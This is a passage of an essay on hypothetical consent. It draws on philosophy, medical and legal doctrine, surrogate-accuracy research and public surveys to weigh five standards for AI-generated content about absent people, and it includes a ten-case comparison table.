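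Enoch suggests imagining an ideal adviser who has the colleague's interests at heart, and asking what this adviser would want done to the colleague as he actually is, resentments included. This replaces the question of what the colleague would say if asked. The adviser would presumably tell the borrower to leave the book alone. In the case of sex, the adviser would also consider that the person had not consented, and Enoch thinks it very plausible that the adviser would then say no.

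More simply, an assistant can ask how the absent person would react on learning that the user had gone ahead without asking them. This question covers the cases of the resentful colleague, Daniel at the office and the modest man. It does not replace sovereignty, because someone can have the final say over a matter and still not mind when a friend takes it over.

### Asked, informed or rational

A standard of hypothetical consent has to specify the conditions under which the imagined person answers. The simplest condition is that someone asks her. This keeps the answer close to the actual person, faults included, and it seemed to be enough for the unconscious patient. But people say yes for bad reasons. The elderly father who hates being a nuisance would agree to a speech about his incontinence. Dworkin imagines a poker player who would have accepted an unwelcome rule only because he badly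 wanted to play. Both the player and the father could admit that they would have given in and add that they were lucky nobody raised the matter.

Adding information helps in other cases. The man at the bridge would refuse to be held back if merely asked, but would agree if he knew the danger. Information can also change consent to refusal. The divorcing friend might agree to the user's "getting some help" with a reply, then object on learning that the help came from a company that might store her messages. The standard must therefore specify what she would know, which should include at least who will see the messages and what the user wants to do with them. Enoch thinks that an informed answer, like a conscious one, can still count despite the Transitivity Argument, because it doesn't matter why the man would have stayed off the bridge.

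Requiring the imagined person to be rational is riskier. The answer still depends on her if "rational" means good at pursuing her own goals. But if it means responding correctly to the reasons there are, asking what she would accept is close to asking what those reasons are, and the Transitivity Argument regains its force. An assistant using the second meaning could decide that disliking chatbots is irrational, conclude that the friend would "rationally" agree, and carry on. It would then be applying the normative reading of the reasonable-objection standard but treating the result as her consent.

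Enoch's own condition lies between what the person would say if she were informed and what she would say if she were rational. It excludes attitudes she would like to be rid of but keeps her deep commitments, including unreasonable ones. That makes it more faithful to her than the rational version, but anyone applying it needs to know a great deal about her. Doctors and relatives who decide for unconscious patients face the same difficulty, though they have more information than a pasted message provides.

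Stark defends highly idealised versions of hypothetical consent for a more limited purpose. She accepts that hypothetical consent can't create obligations that others may enforce. If a stranger weeds her garden unasked and then demands $25, he has no right to the money, even if she would have agreed to that price. But she argues that the choices of ideal people in ideal circumstances can show that a general principle is justified. They can also give people reasons to follow moral principles such as Scanlon's, which nobody proposes to enforce by state coercion.

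On Stark's view, a developer might be able to defend a general rule about absent people, such as one that lets users get help answering messages, by showing that ideally placed people would choose it. That would not show that the divorcing friend has waived any claim of her own. Enoch reads Stark as holding that hypothetical consent affects a person's own reasons and doesn't directly change how others may treat her. If so, the friend might have some reason to be tolerant of the user, but the user would still not have her permission.

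### People who ought to agree

David Estlund's theory of normative consent asks what a person ought to say if asked for consent, rather than what he would say, because some people would wrongly refuse. Estlund developed the theory in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) to explain why people can have a duty to obey someone whose authority they never accepted. In his example, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe wrongly refuses. Estlund thinks it would be absurd if Joe escaped the duty to obey her just by being despicable.

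He supports this by comparing refusal with consent. Everyone accepts that consent can be void, for instance when someone gives it under threat, and Estlund asks why a refusal should not also be void when it is wrong. If it is void, Joe's position is the same as if he had agreed. Estlund extends the idea to people nobody asked. If Joe would have been under the flight attendant's authority whichever answer he gave, it can hardly matter that she had no time to ask him.

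The theory seems promising for the manager who would never let an employee describe how he touched her. But Estlund does not think all wrongful refusals are void. He holds that a refusal of sex always stands, even when the person was wrong to refuse. A man who has often borrowed his friend's car and now meanly refuses to lend his own also keeps his right to refuse. But a roommate who never lets anyone play the stereo eventually loses the right to refuse. Estlund admits he has no firm criterion for which refusals are void. He notes that voiding the first two refusals would let someone interfere with another person's body or property, but he doubts that this draws the line in quite the right place.

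On that rough criterion, the manager's refusal looks like the roommate's, because an accurate complaint doesn't interfere with his body or property. A person's refusal to appear in a realistic sexual image would remain valid if using her likeness is enough like using her body. But Estlund's argument gives only limited support to either conclusion because it concerns authority. He points out that voiding a refusal of authority creates a duty to obey but doesn't permit anyone to do anything.

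Critics doubt that the theory works even for authority. Enoch thinks it is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because whatever makes a refusal wrong may already explain the duty. Hagemeier (2022) makes a similar objection and adds that cancelling a refusal leaves it without effect but does not produce consent. Edmundson (2011) argues that theories of this kind have too few of the virtues of real consent to show that citizens must obey the state.

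Frank's *Against Normative Consent* poses a dilemma for Estlund's appeal to a duty to consent. Sometimes that duty repeats one the person already has. A person must not kill his neighbour, so a supposed duty to promise not to kill him adds nothing. In other cases the duty leaves the person a choice. Someone who has agreed to lend each neighbour one garden tool a month must lend something, but no neighbour may take the hedge trimmer just because its owner had to agree to some loan.

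Both halves of the dilemma apply to content about absent people. The employee may describe what her manager did because she is entitled to complain about it, so there is no need to imagine that he owed her his consent. A brother who ought to let his sister write something about their childhood is like the man with the tools. He may be wrong to refuse her everything, but he can still choose which of his own secrets she may write about.

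## Hypothetical consent in medicine, research and law

Hospitals, research boards and courts act on predictions about what people would agree to, although philosophers dispute what such predictions can justify. These institutions do so only under certain conditions, most commonly when nobody can ask the person in time.

### Emergency treatment

A doctor who operates on a competent adult without consent usually commits a legal wrong, even if the operation succeeds. Buchner and Freye explain in *Informed consent in German medical law* (2022) that German courts have taken this view since 1894. The German Civil Code makes an exception for treatment that cannot wait, if doctors can't get the patient's consent in time and the treatment matches her presumed will. To find out what she would want, doctors consider what she has said in the past and ask people close to her. They may rely on what an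 average patient would want only if careful enquiries reveal nothing about her own wishes.

American law reaches a similar result with less enquiry. The second Restatement of Torts protects someone who acts in an emergency to prevent harm to another person, even without evidence that she would agree, provided he has no reason to believe she would decline. This rule makes sense when most people want to be saved and mistakenly holding back could kill them.

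An actual refusal overrides hypothetical consent. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an unconscious woman arrived at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. Her purse contained a card stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. The doctor knew about the card but gave her transfusions, which may well have saved her life. She sued him for battery and won $20,000. He could not rely on what accident victims generally want because he had evidence of what this patient wanted.

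### Advance directives, substituted judgment and best interests

When a patient loses the ability to make decisions for months or permanently, for example through dementia, American clinicians usually follow three steps in order. They first look for an advance directive, in which the patient recorded her wishes while she could. If that doesn't settle the matter, a surrogate, often a relative, applies *substituted judgment* and tries to decide as the patient would have. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate applies the *best-interests standard* and chooses what would be best for her.

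The first step often fails. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), most people never write a directive, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Hospitals may also fail to record what patients tell them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time.

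*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Suppose a woman with severe dementia used to insist that she would rather die than live on a feeding tube, but now seems content. Substituted judgment counts against the tube, though her best interests may favour it. A relative could be certain that she would have refused the tube and still doubt that he should follow that decision.

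Surrogates do not reliably distinguish what a patient would want from what is best for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a finding that 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. English law deliberately combines the two standards. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the governing test but requires whoever decides to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

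### Guardians and lawyers

Courts can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't manage her own affairs. The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017), a model that US states may adopt, requires the guardian to make the decision the adult would make if she were able. The guardian may depart from that decision if it would unreasonably harm her, and decides according to her best interests when her likely decision is unknown. A judge should not appoint a guardian if a less restrictive arrangement, such as help understanding her options, would meet her needs.

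Lawyers must be even slower to make decisions for a client. Rule 1.14 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on clients with diminished capacity, requires a lawyer to keep the relationship as normal as reasonably possible. Suppose an elderly client with memory problems wants to give her house to a new acquaintance. Her lawyer can't block the gift merely because he thinks it is foolish. He may take protective action only if her capacity has diminished, she risks substantial harm and she can't adequately act in her own interest. Even then he may disclose only what her protection requires, so he could tell her daughter about the planned gift but not about an old affair the client mentioned in the same meeting.

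### Research without consent

American researchers normally need consent from the people they study. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, may waive this requirement under federal rules known as 45 CFR 46.116. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets five conditions:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver
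- if the research uses identifiable private information, researchers could not practicably do it without identifying people
- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare
- whenever appropriate, people will receive further information afterwards.

The condition about identifiable information is the newest. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces an earlier version of the rule that has only the other four. For years the waiver did not apply to studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. The agency introduced a similar exception for minimal-risk clinical investigations in December 2023 with *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent for Minimal Risk Clinical Investigations*.

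None of the five conditions concerns what the people would have said if asked. The waiver is therefore closer to a strict version of the harm standard, with an added necessity requirement, than to hypothetical consent. But if someone has actually refused a request for broad consent to future research on her identifiable records, a board can't waive her consent to that use.

Boards also struggle to interpret whether and how to use the conditions for a full waiver, as SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, observed in 2013. Much depends on how they interpret the word "practicably". The committee had earlier advised boards not to judge practicability solely by convenience, cost or speed, since almost any researcher could save time by not asking for consent.

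A research participant's relatives may need protection too. The regulations define a human subject partly as a living person about whom researchers obtain identifiable private information, so a person can qualify without taking part in the study. The issue became a public controversy after Virginia Commonwealth University sent a questionnaire to a woman in a twin study and her father read it. The questions covered her relatives' health, including whether her father had had depression or had abnormal genitals. He objected that the university was collecting his medical history without his consent. In 2000 federal officials suspended research at the university, partly because of how it had handled his complaint.

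A federal advisory committee later concluded that relatives do not automatically become research subjects when a participant describes them. Each board has to decide whether they do, based on factors such as how sensitive the information is and how researchers will record it. If the relatives do count as subjects, the board can still waive their consent when the study meets the conditions for a waiver. The father's situation is much like the divorcing friend's, because someone close to each of them gave an organisation personal details about them for a respectable purpose. Unlike the friend, the father found out.

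### Presumed and hypothetical consent in Germany

German lawyers distinguish two ideas that philosophers writing in English tend to group together. *Presumed consent* applies when someone has to act before the person affected can answer. *Hypothetical consent*, in the narrower German sense, is a defence for a doctor who gave a patient too little information or gave it too late. The doctor argues that the patient would have agreed even if properly informed.

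Presumed consent can justify acts that benefit only the person who does them. In *Übersicht*, a handout for criminal law students in Freiburg, Kunovic, Wache and Degen (2025) give the example of someone who takes a friend's bicycle to the station to catch his train. Lecture notes from the Universität Bonn describe a traveller who needs coins for a machine and gets them by changing money at the tip plate in an unattended motorway toilet. In such cases the owner would probably agree, because the two people are close or the intrusion is trivial.

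An actual answer always takes priority over presumed consent, and nobody can rely on presumed consent if he could reasonably have asked the owner in time. He must also act on the answer the owner would probably give, even if another answer would be more reasonable. Kunovic and colleagues explain that what people commonly regard as normal and reasonable is at most evidence of the owner's will, to be used only when nothing suggests that the owner would think differently. Someone who knows that his friend hates lending her bicycle can't presume her consent just because most people would lend theirs.

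In May 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, considered both doctrines in one case. A woman had gone into hospital for surgery to lift her bladder and vaginal walls. She claimed she had expressly refused to have her uterus removed. When a doctor told her the plan included removing it, she was so taken aback that the doctor called in the chief surgeon to explain. The plan was to check the body of the uterus for cancer and then cut it up inside the abdomen. During the operation the surgeon found he could not do the check, so he removed the whole uterus, including the cervix, through the vagina.

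A lower court accepted that the woman would have agreed. It reasoned that cutting up an unchecked uterus could have spread cancer cells, and that complete removal was the only sensible course. She said she would have waited, but the court did not believe her. The BGH overturned the decision and sent the case back for a new hearing. It held that the lower court should have asked how she would have responded to full and accurate information before surgery. The danger of spreading cancer cells arose only from the operation that the surgeon had abandoned. Presumed consent could not justify the complete removal either, because the surgeon could have stopped and asked her once she was awake.

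Hypothetical consent is controversial because it can excuse a doctor for not informing a patient when he could easily have done so. If he can often persuade a court afterwards that she would have agreed, he has less reason to inform her beforehand. The court also has to work out what she would have decided years later, when everyone knows how the operation turned out. The dispute is sharper in criminal law. In *La justificación de la intervención médica curativa*, Puppe (2007) describes the defence as a new justification for treating a badly informed patient. Critics object that it almost frees doctors from the risk of punishment even when they deliberately withhold information. In *Die hypothetische Einwilligung im Strafrecht*, Sturm (2016) traces the controversy to different conceptions of autonomy. If autonomy includes having the final say, a doctor who treats a patient without properly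 informing her wrongs her even if she would have agreed.

The civil courts have kept the defence but made it hard to use. The doctor must meet a strict standard of proof, so that he can't use the defence to get round the patient's right to information. The patient first has to make it plausible that proper information would have left her genuinely torn over whether to consent. As Landesärztekammer Hessen, the medical association of the state of Hesse, advised its members in 2024, she does not have to show that she would have refused.

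The predicted agreement must also cover what the doctor actually did. In November 2025, the BGH considered the case of a woman whose doctors had told her about the risks of brain tumour surgery only the evening before. The lower court found that with earlier notice she would have sought a second opinion and then had the same operation at a later date. The BGH held that this did not amount to hypothetical consent to the operation she had. The hospital could still try to prove separately that a later operation would have caused the same injuries. In a 2016 case, a patient had not consented to the surgeon who operated on him, and the BGH refused to let the defendants argue that a different surgeon could lawfully have done the operation.

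### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgment depends on surrogates knowing what patients would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), is the best-known test of whether they do. It covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Each study asked patients which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, such as in a coma after a stroke, and separately asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses.

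Surrogates whom the patients had chosen predicted no better than next of kin, and surrogates did not predict better when they had discussed treatment with the patient. The predictions were about hypothetical cases, and surrogates under stress beside a hospital bed may do worse. On the other hand, more than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, a subject on which healthy people may not have settled views.

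Later evidence is similar on accuracy but less clear about whether discussion improves it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of the studies it lists, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In another, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, summarises research in which discussion mainly made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. Discussion could therefore make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

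Percentages like these can also overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because someone who always gives the popular answer will often be right. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) studied 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. Nearly all the patients wanted it, and surrogates identified one of the five who did not. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, accuracy was 87%, but surrogates identified only two of the 19 patients who preferred the procedure. Kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was never above 0.18.

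The direction of surrogates' errors seems to depend on the question. In the same study, surrogates wrongly predicted refusal for 34 of the 43 patients who would have joined a standard clinical trial. They wrongly predicted agreement for 18 others, so they erred towards caution overall. Hope can lead surrogates to err in the other direction. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* reports research by Zier and colleagues in which surrogates interpreted doctors' prognoses too optimistically, which can lead to treatment that does not reflect the patient's values.

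### Predicting from what most people want

Because relatives so often mispredict what patients would want, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, asked whether a computer could predict this as well as they do from survey data. They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter his characteristics and condition, and the program would report what similar people want. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics, that would be strong evidence that he would too.

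The researchers tested a much cruder version. Surveys had found that most Americans would not want treatment to keep them alive if they could never again reason, remember or communicate. For example, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The program therefore predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and would not want it otherwise. Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers predicted that the patient would want treatment if the prognosis was described in hopeful terms and would not want it if the terms were gloomy.

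This rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates, including relatives who had known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios. Their accuracy was probably that high because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The rule was based on public opinion, and its prediction was the same for everyone with the same prognosis, regardless of age, religion or anything else personal.

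Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in more detail in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences and record traits such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with given traits would choose.

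One objection to such a model is that it treats the patient as a member of a group. Shalowitz and colleagues reply that it doesn't assume everyone in a group agrees, because it uses only traits that data connect with preferences and reports how strong the connection is. This answers the charge of crude stereotyping, but it doesn't help the one man in ten who would want antibiotics, since his traits look the same as everyone else's.

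Another version of the objection applies even if the prediction is right. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) describes the view that a prediction respects a patient's autonomy only if it uses information she would accept as relevant to her preferences. A Catholic might be happy for doctors to consider her faith but resent a prediction based on her postcode. The paper proposes using the patient's own writings and records instead, an approach that now relies on language models.

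Surrogates seem willing to use such tools as advice. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea. They wanted to decide for themselves how to use the prediction, and some feared that it would be biased against minority groups or that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use it, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

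### From patients to absent friends

The medical cases give weak support to most AI content about absent people. An unconscious patient can't answer, delay may kill her, and the doctor acts for her benefit. If a user wants a comic poem about a friend's divorce, the user can text the friend to ask permission, waiting a day does no harm, and the poem is for the user's amusement.

The user's request for help replying to her friend is harder to classify. It partly serves the friend, who is distressed, may get a kinder answer, and would suffer somewhat if it came late. The user could ask the friend for consent, but a German lawyer might doubt that she could *reasonably* ask, because asking would burden the friend. The birthday song in Priya's voice is more like the borrowed bicycle, at least if the party starts before Priya lands. A post about Daniel's rehab is not, because his colleague could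 ask him over lunch.

Uncertainty about a person's wishes should also be handled differently in medicine and in AI content. A doctor who knows nothing about an accident victim treats her because withholding treatment could kill her. When an AI writes about an absent person, it is usually safer to leave out a doubtful detail, such as Daniel's rehab, and let the user add it if Daniel agrees.

Several medical and legal safeguards also apply to AI content about absent people. The most useful is the rule that a person's wishes should be predicted only when the person can't be asked. An assistant can't contact Daniel, but it can suggest that the user check with him before posting. It can reserve that suggestion for content that matters, so that users don't learn to ignore it. Evidence that a person actually refused should override any argument based on what most people would accept. If the user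 mentions that her friend has asked people not to discuss the divorce, the assistant has evidence similar to the card in the purse, at least for the poem.

The research rule on identifiable information also applies here, and it supports helping with the divorce messages while using only the details the reply needs. Like the German courts, an assistant can ask whether the person would agree to this wording, for this audience, at this time. Daniel's willingness to have rehab mentioned in a speech would not cover a public post. The surrogate studies give an assistant reason to be modest about its answer. Relatives who had known a patient for years often failed to spot an unusual preference, and an assistant may have only a few pasted messages, chosen by the person who wants the content.

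Independent review is difficult to reproduce with an AI assistant. A researcher can't grant her own waiver, and a German doctor has to persuade a judge that the patient would have consented. An AI assistant is separate from the user, but it works for the user and hears only the user's side. Some of the checking must therefore come from the company's general rules, which it can write before any particular user makes a request. The research rules require telling people afterwards whenever appropriate, but with an AI assistant this is up to the user.

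## Cases the standards classify differently

A developer choosing between the five standards needs to know which requests the standards would treat differently. In each of the ten cases below, the absent person has not agreed to the content.

1. A friend confides that she has had a miscarriage, and the user privately asks an assistant how to support her.
2. A woman wants help writing a truthful complaint to the police about an abusive former partner.
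3. A user wants to post a kind poem about a colleague on the office noticeboard, and mentions that he hates attention.
4. A university student wants a sexual image of an adult classmate. Nobody else will ever see it.
5. A user wants a satirical sketch about the broken promises of a thin-skinned head of government.
6. A user wants a summary of her team's group chat to send to their manager. In the chat, a colleague told the team that he has bipolar disorder.
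7. A woman is writing a memoir of her dead father, including the drinking that he hid from everyone outside the family.
8. A user is curious about a new neighbour and wants a profile of her, compiled from years of public posts.
9. A user wants to imitate a friend's voice for a joke at a small party. The friend would say yes if asked, and wouldn't mind that nobody did.
10. A user has a photograph of a stranger crying on a train and wants a mocking caption to post with it. Where they live, people film strangers all the time.

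The verdicts in the table follow the definitions literally. The reasonable-objection standard blocks content only if the person would object and would have good reason to. The privacy column uses the normative reading, because judges usually ask what people are entitled to expect. The hypothetical-consent column uses the predictive reading, which here means predicting whether the person would agree if someone asked them and explained what the content is for. A dagger marks a verdict that would change under the other reading or, for reasonable objection, if only one of the two conditions were required.

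| Case | Harm | Actual consent | Reasonable objection | Expectation of privacy | Hypothetical consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Miscarriage advice | Allow | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| 2. Complaint about a former partner | Block | Block | Allow † | Allow | Block † |
| 3. Kind public poem | Allow | Block | Block | Allow | Block |
| 4. Private sexual image | Allow | Block | Block | Allow | Block |
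| 5. Political satire | Allow | Block | Allow † | Allow | Block † |
| 6. Diagnosis in a chat summary | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| 7. Memoir of a dead father | Allow | Block | Allow † | Block | Block † |
| 8. Profile from public posts | Allow | Block | Block | Block † | Block |
| 9. Friend's voice | Allow | Block | Allow † | Allow | Allow |
| 10. Mocking caption | Allow | Block | Block | Block † | Block |

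The group-chat summary is the only case that all five standards classify the same way. The colleague told his teammates about his diagnosis but not his manager, who might pass him over for promotion because of it. He would refuse consent if asked, and with good reason. The assistant can solve most of the problem by leaving out the diagnosis. A standard of actual consent would still rule out the rest of the summary, because nobody in the chat has agreed to one.

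The harm standard and actual consent classify eight of the ten cases differently, more than any other pair. Harm and hypothetical consent come next, with six. Actual and hypothetical consent differ in only two, the miscarriage advice and the friend's voice, because most of the other absent people would say no if asked. Among the three middle standards, privacy and hypothetical consent differ in five cases, privacy and reasonable objection in four, and reasonable objection and hypothetical consent in three. The totals depend on which cases are listed, so the reasons for the differences matter more than the counts.

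Reasonable objection and hypothetical consent classify three cases differently only because of how each standard is read. Their columns become identical if hypothetical consent means the answer people would have good reason to give, or if reasonable objection depends only on whether people would in fact object. At least in these cases, a developer's choice between predicting people's responses and judging which responses would be reasonable matters more than the choice between the two standards.

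### When the user has a good reason

Taken literally, neither the harm standard nor the expectation-of-privacy test depends on why the user wants the content, which leads to three verdicts that few people would defend. The harm standard blocks the complaint to the police because it could send the former partner to prison. The privacy test blocks the miscarriage advice because the friend discussed her health in confidence. It also blocks the memoir because the father could reasonably expect his family to keep quiet about his drinking.

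The harm standard and the privacy test can both be corrected by taking justifications into account. Mill accepted that some damage is justified, and English judges weigh a person's privacy against the reasons for disclosure. With these corrections, the harm standard allows the complaint and blocks only the group-chat summary. The privacy test allows the advice and probably the memoir, so it differs from reasonable objection only on the poem and the sexual image, neither of which discloses a private fact.

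The reasonable-objection standard needs no such addition, because judging whether an objection is reasonable already involves comparing what the absent person and the user would each lose. For example, the friend who had the miscarriage loses little if the user asks for advice without naming her, while a user who gets no advice might say something hurtful.

The prediction that this friend would agree is less certain than it looks. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults, 25% of those asked had used AI to get advice on a personal matter, and 50% had not and would not consider it. Some of that 50% might also dislike a friend consulting an AI about their miscarriage. But people who won't use a chatbot for their own problems may not mind a worried friend using one, and YouGov did not ask about that.

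### People who object without good reason

The former partner, the head of government and the father would all refuse if asked. If hypothetical consent means predicting what a person would actually say, each of them therefore has a veto. Under the reasonable-objection standard, they have no veto if their objection is unreasonable.

The former partner, like the violent husband whose wife wanted an account for her lawyer, has no right to his victim's silence. The privacy test gives the same result, since he can't reasonably expect her to hide his violence from the police.

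The head of government has a slightly better complaint, because ridicule is unpleasant. But the sketch concerns promises made in public, and a principle that let leaders block satire would burden citizens far more than the sketch burdens the leader. The harm standard allows the sketch for a different reason, since one sketch is unlikely to do a head of government any real damage. If it did, the harm standard would again need its exception for justified damage.

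Public opinion is less permissive about pictures. In the American survey, 59% thought AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures, and 21% thought they should. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* found stronger opposition in Britain, by 72% to 12%. A developer who treated these surveys as evidence of what leaders may reasonably object to could ban realistic satirical pictures.

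However, neither question mentioned satire, and the respondents may have been thinking of fakes that deceive people. Kugler and Pace (2021) offer some support for this in *Deepfake Privacy*. In their main study, they asked a representative sample of American adults about videos that used someone's likeness without consent. Participants thought non-pornographic deepfakes were substantially less wrongful if they were labelled as fictional or did not show inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use. A labelled picture of a prime minister fleeing from a pile of unpaid bills would probably bother people less than a fake recording of him taking a bribe.

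The father's objection is the hardest of the three to judge. While he was alive, he could have lost his job or his friends if his daughter had published. That can no longer happen, and he can no longer change his mind, so if she needed his consent, she could never publish an honest account of her childhood. His objection to the chapters on his drinking is therefore fairly weak. He would have a stronger objection to her printing love letters that she found after his death and that had nothing to do with her life.

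The harm standard allows the memoir only if dead people have no interests left to damage. Some philosophers think a person's interest in their reputation survives death, and on that view an unflattering memoir harms its dead subject. Many people also seem to think the dead keep some claim over their likeness. In the YouGov survey, 55% considered it unacceptable for filmmakers to re-create dead actors with AI, and 20% considered it acceptable. But 62% objected to giving an AI character a role that a human actor would normally play, so some of the opposition may come from a dislike of AI in films.

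### Unusual sensitivities

Suppose a user asks an AI for a kind poem about a colleague. Most people would enjoy such a poem about themselves, but this colleague would hate it. The harm standard allows the poem because brief embarrassment does not damage his interests, and the privacy test allows it because it reveals nothing private. Hypothetical consent rules it out because he would say no.

The colleague would clearly object, so the result under the reasonable-objection standard depends on whether his dislike of attention is a good reason. Anyone can have reason to avoid being put on display, and he has more to lose from it than most people. The user could give him the poem in a card instead, which would keep nearly everything that makes it a nice gesture. His objection to the public version is therefore reasonable. Under a stricter test based only on whether a typical colleague would reasonably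 object, the user could post the poem on the noticeboard.

Some unusual sensitivities deserve less respect than others. Suppose the colleague would object only because he thinks women should not write about men. Hypothetical consent would still block the poem, because that standard depends only on whether he would consent. The reasonable-objection standard would allow it, because his objection rests on a mistaken belief about what women owe him.

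The assistant knows about this colleague's feelings only because the user mentioned them. Without that remark, it would have to rely on what most colleagues would say, and it would write the poem. The reasonable-objection standard and both readings of hypothetical consent would then give the wrong answer.

### Wrongs without harm

The harm standard allows the sexual image of the classmate only because the case is defined so that nobody else will see it. In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) stress that any such file, unlike a sexual fantasy, can leak. In practice, a developer who uses the harm standard therefore has good reason to block these images too.

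Even if the guarantee held, the classmate would have a strong objection, and she would almost certainly refuse if asked. The student loses nothing he is entitled to when the assistant declines.

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, tested how many people would object to something like this. They surveyed 315 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each participant read three of eighteen scenarios in which someone used AI to make a realistic video of them, and had to assume that they did not know the video existed. The scenarios varied three things:

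- who made the video: an intimate partner or a stranger
- what it showed the participant doing: performing a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport
- why the person made it: to harm the participant, for entertainment or for sexual pleasure.

Participants then rated how acceptable it was to create the video, to share it privately or publicly, for a recipient to pass it on, and for someone else to look for it.

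In the median scenario, about 90% of people found creating the video somewhat or totally unacceptable, even before anyone shared it, and about 94% rejected each kind of sharing. Even in the sexual scenario that people minded least, in which a partner made the video for his or her own sexual pleasure, 82% rejected it. Only about 53% objected to someone looking for the video, although people who look for such videos give others a reason to make them.

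Opinions varied much more about videos that were not sexual. When a partner made a video for entertainment, 45% of participants found it unacceptable if it showed them saying something, and 32% if it showed them playing a sport. The odds of a more favourable rating for creating a video were about nineteen times higher if the maker wanted entertainment than if he wanted to cause harm, and about seven times higher if he wanted sexual pleasure. Once he shared the video, however, sexual pleasure was no longer rated clearly better than an intention to harm.

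People were also more tolerant of partners than of strangers, unless the partner meant to harm them. Some participants thought intimacy made a private sexual video acceptable, while others thought making one without asking betrayed the partner's trust. So an assistant that knows only that the user and the absent person are a couple can't tell whether that person would mind.

The participants' explanations suggest that both harm and consent matter to them. They most often cited their own lack of consent when they found a video unacceptable, and the absence of harm when they found one acceptable. One participant accepted a sexual video made by a partner on condition that nobody shared it. The study differs slightly from the classmate case, though, because participants could assume that they were unaware of the video and still worry that it might leak.

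Other surveys support the finding that creation alone bothers people and that sharing bothers them more. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, but judged those made only for personal use less harshly than those made for distribution, and those of celebrities less harshly than those of intimate partners. Common Sense Media found that 82% of American teenagers who had seen AI-generated pornography thought creating it without consent should be illegal, though 23% thought AI nudes were less harmful than real ones.

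Kugler and Pace found that labeling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make them seem any less wrongful. In a follow-up study, people judged making and spreading such a deepfake to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This suggests that the objection is not mainly about deception, since a label would address that.

Most people consider sexual deepfakes harmful, which makes it harder to show that people object to something they consider harmless. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, in which 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Yet about 25% accepted, or felt neutral about, viewing, creating, sharing or selling them without the depicted person's consent. At least one in six must therefore have considered these deepfakes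 harmful without clearly condemning them, so judging something harmful did not settle for them whether it was wrong.

### The friend who would have said yes

The joke in the friend's voice is the only case that every standard except actual consent allows. The joke doesn't harm her or reveal anything about her, and she would be happy for the user to make it. Kirkpatrick could still say that the user wrongs her, because the decision was hers to make.

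The purely normative version of reasonable objection comes close to his view. Anyone has reason to want control over what a realistic copy of their voice says, and the user could easily have texted her to ask. She therefore has grounds for a complaint, although she would never make it. She loses those grounds under the normative reading of hypothetical consent, because her complaint is that nobody asked her, and applying that standard means imagining that somebody did.

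Many Americans seem to want a general rule requiring permission. According to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of respondents agreed that people should have protection from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. Someone can support such a rule and still enjoy a friend's unrequested impression of her.

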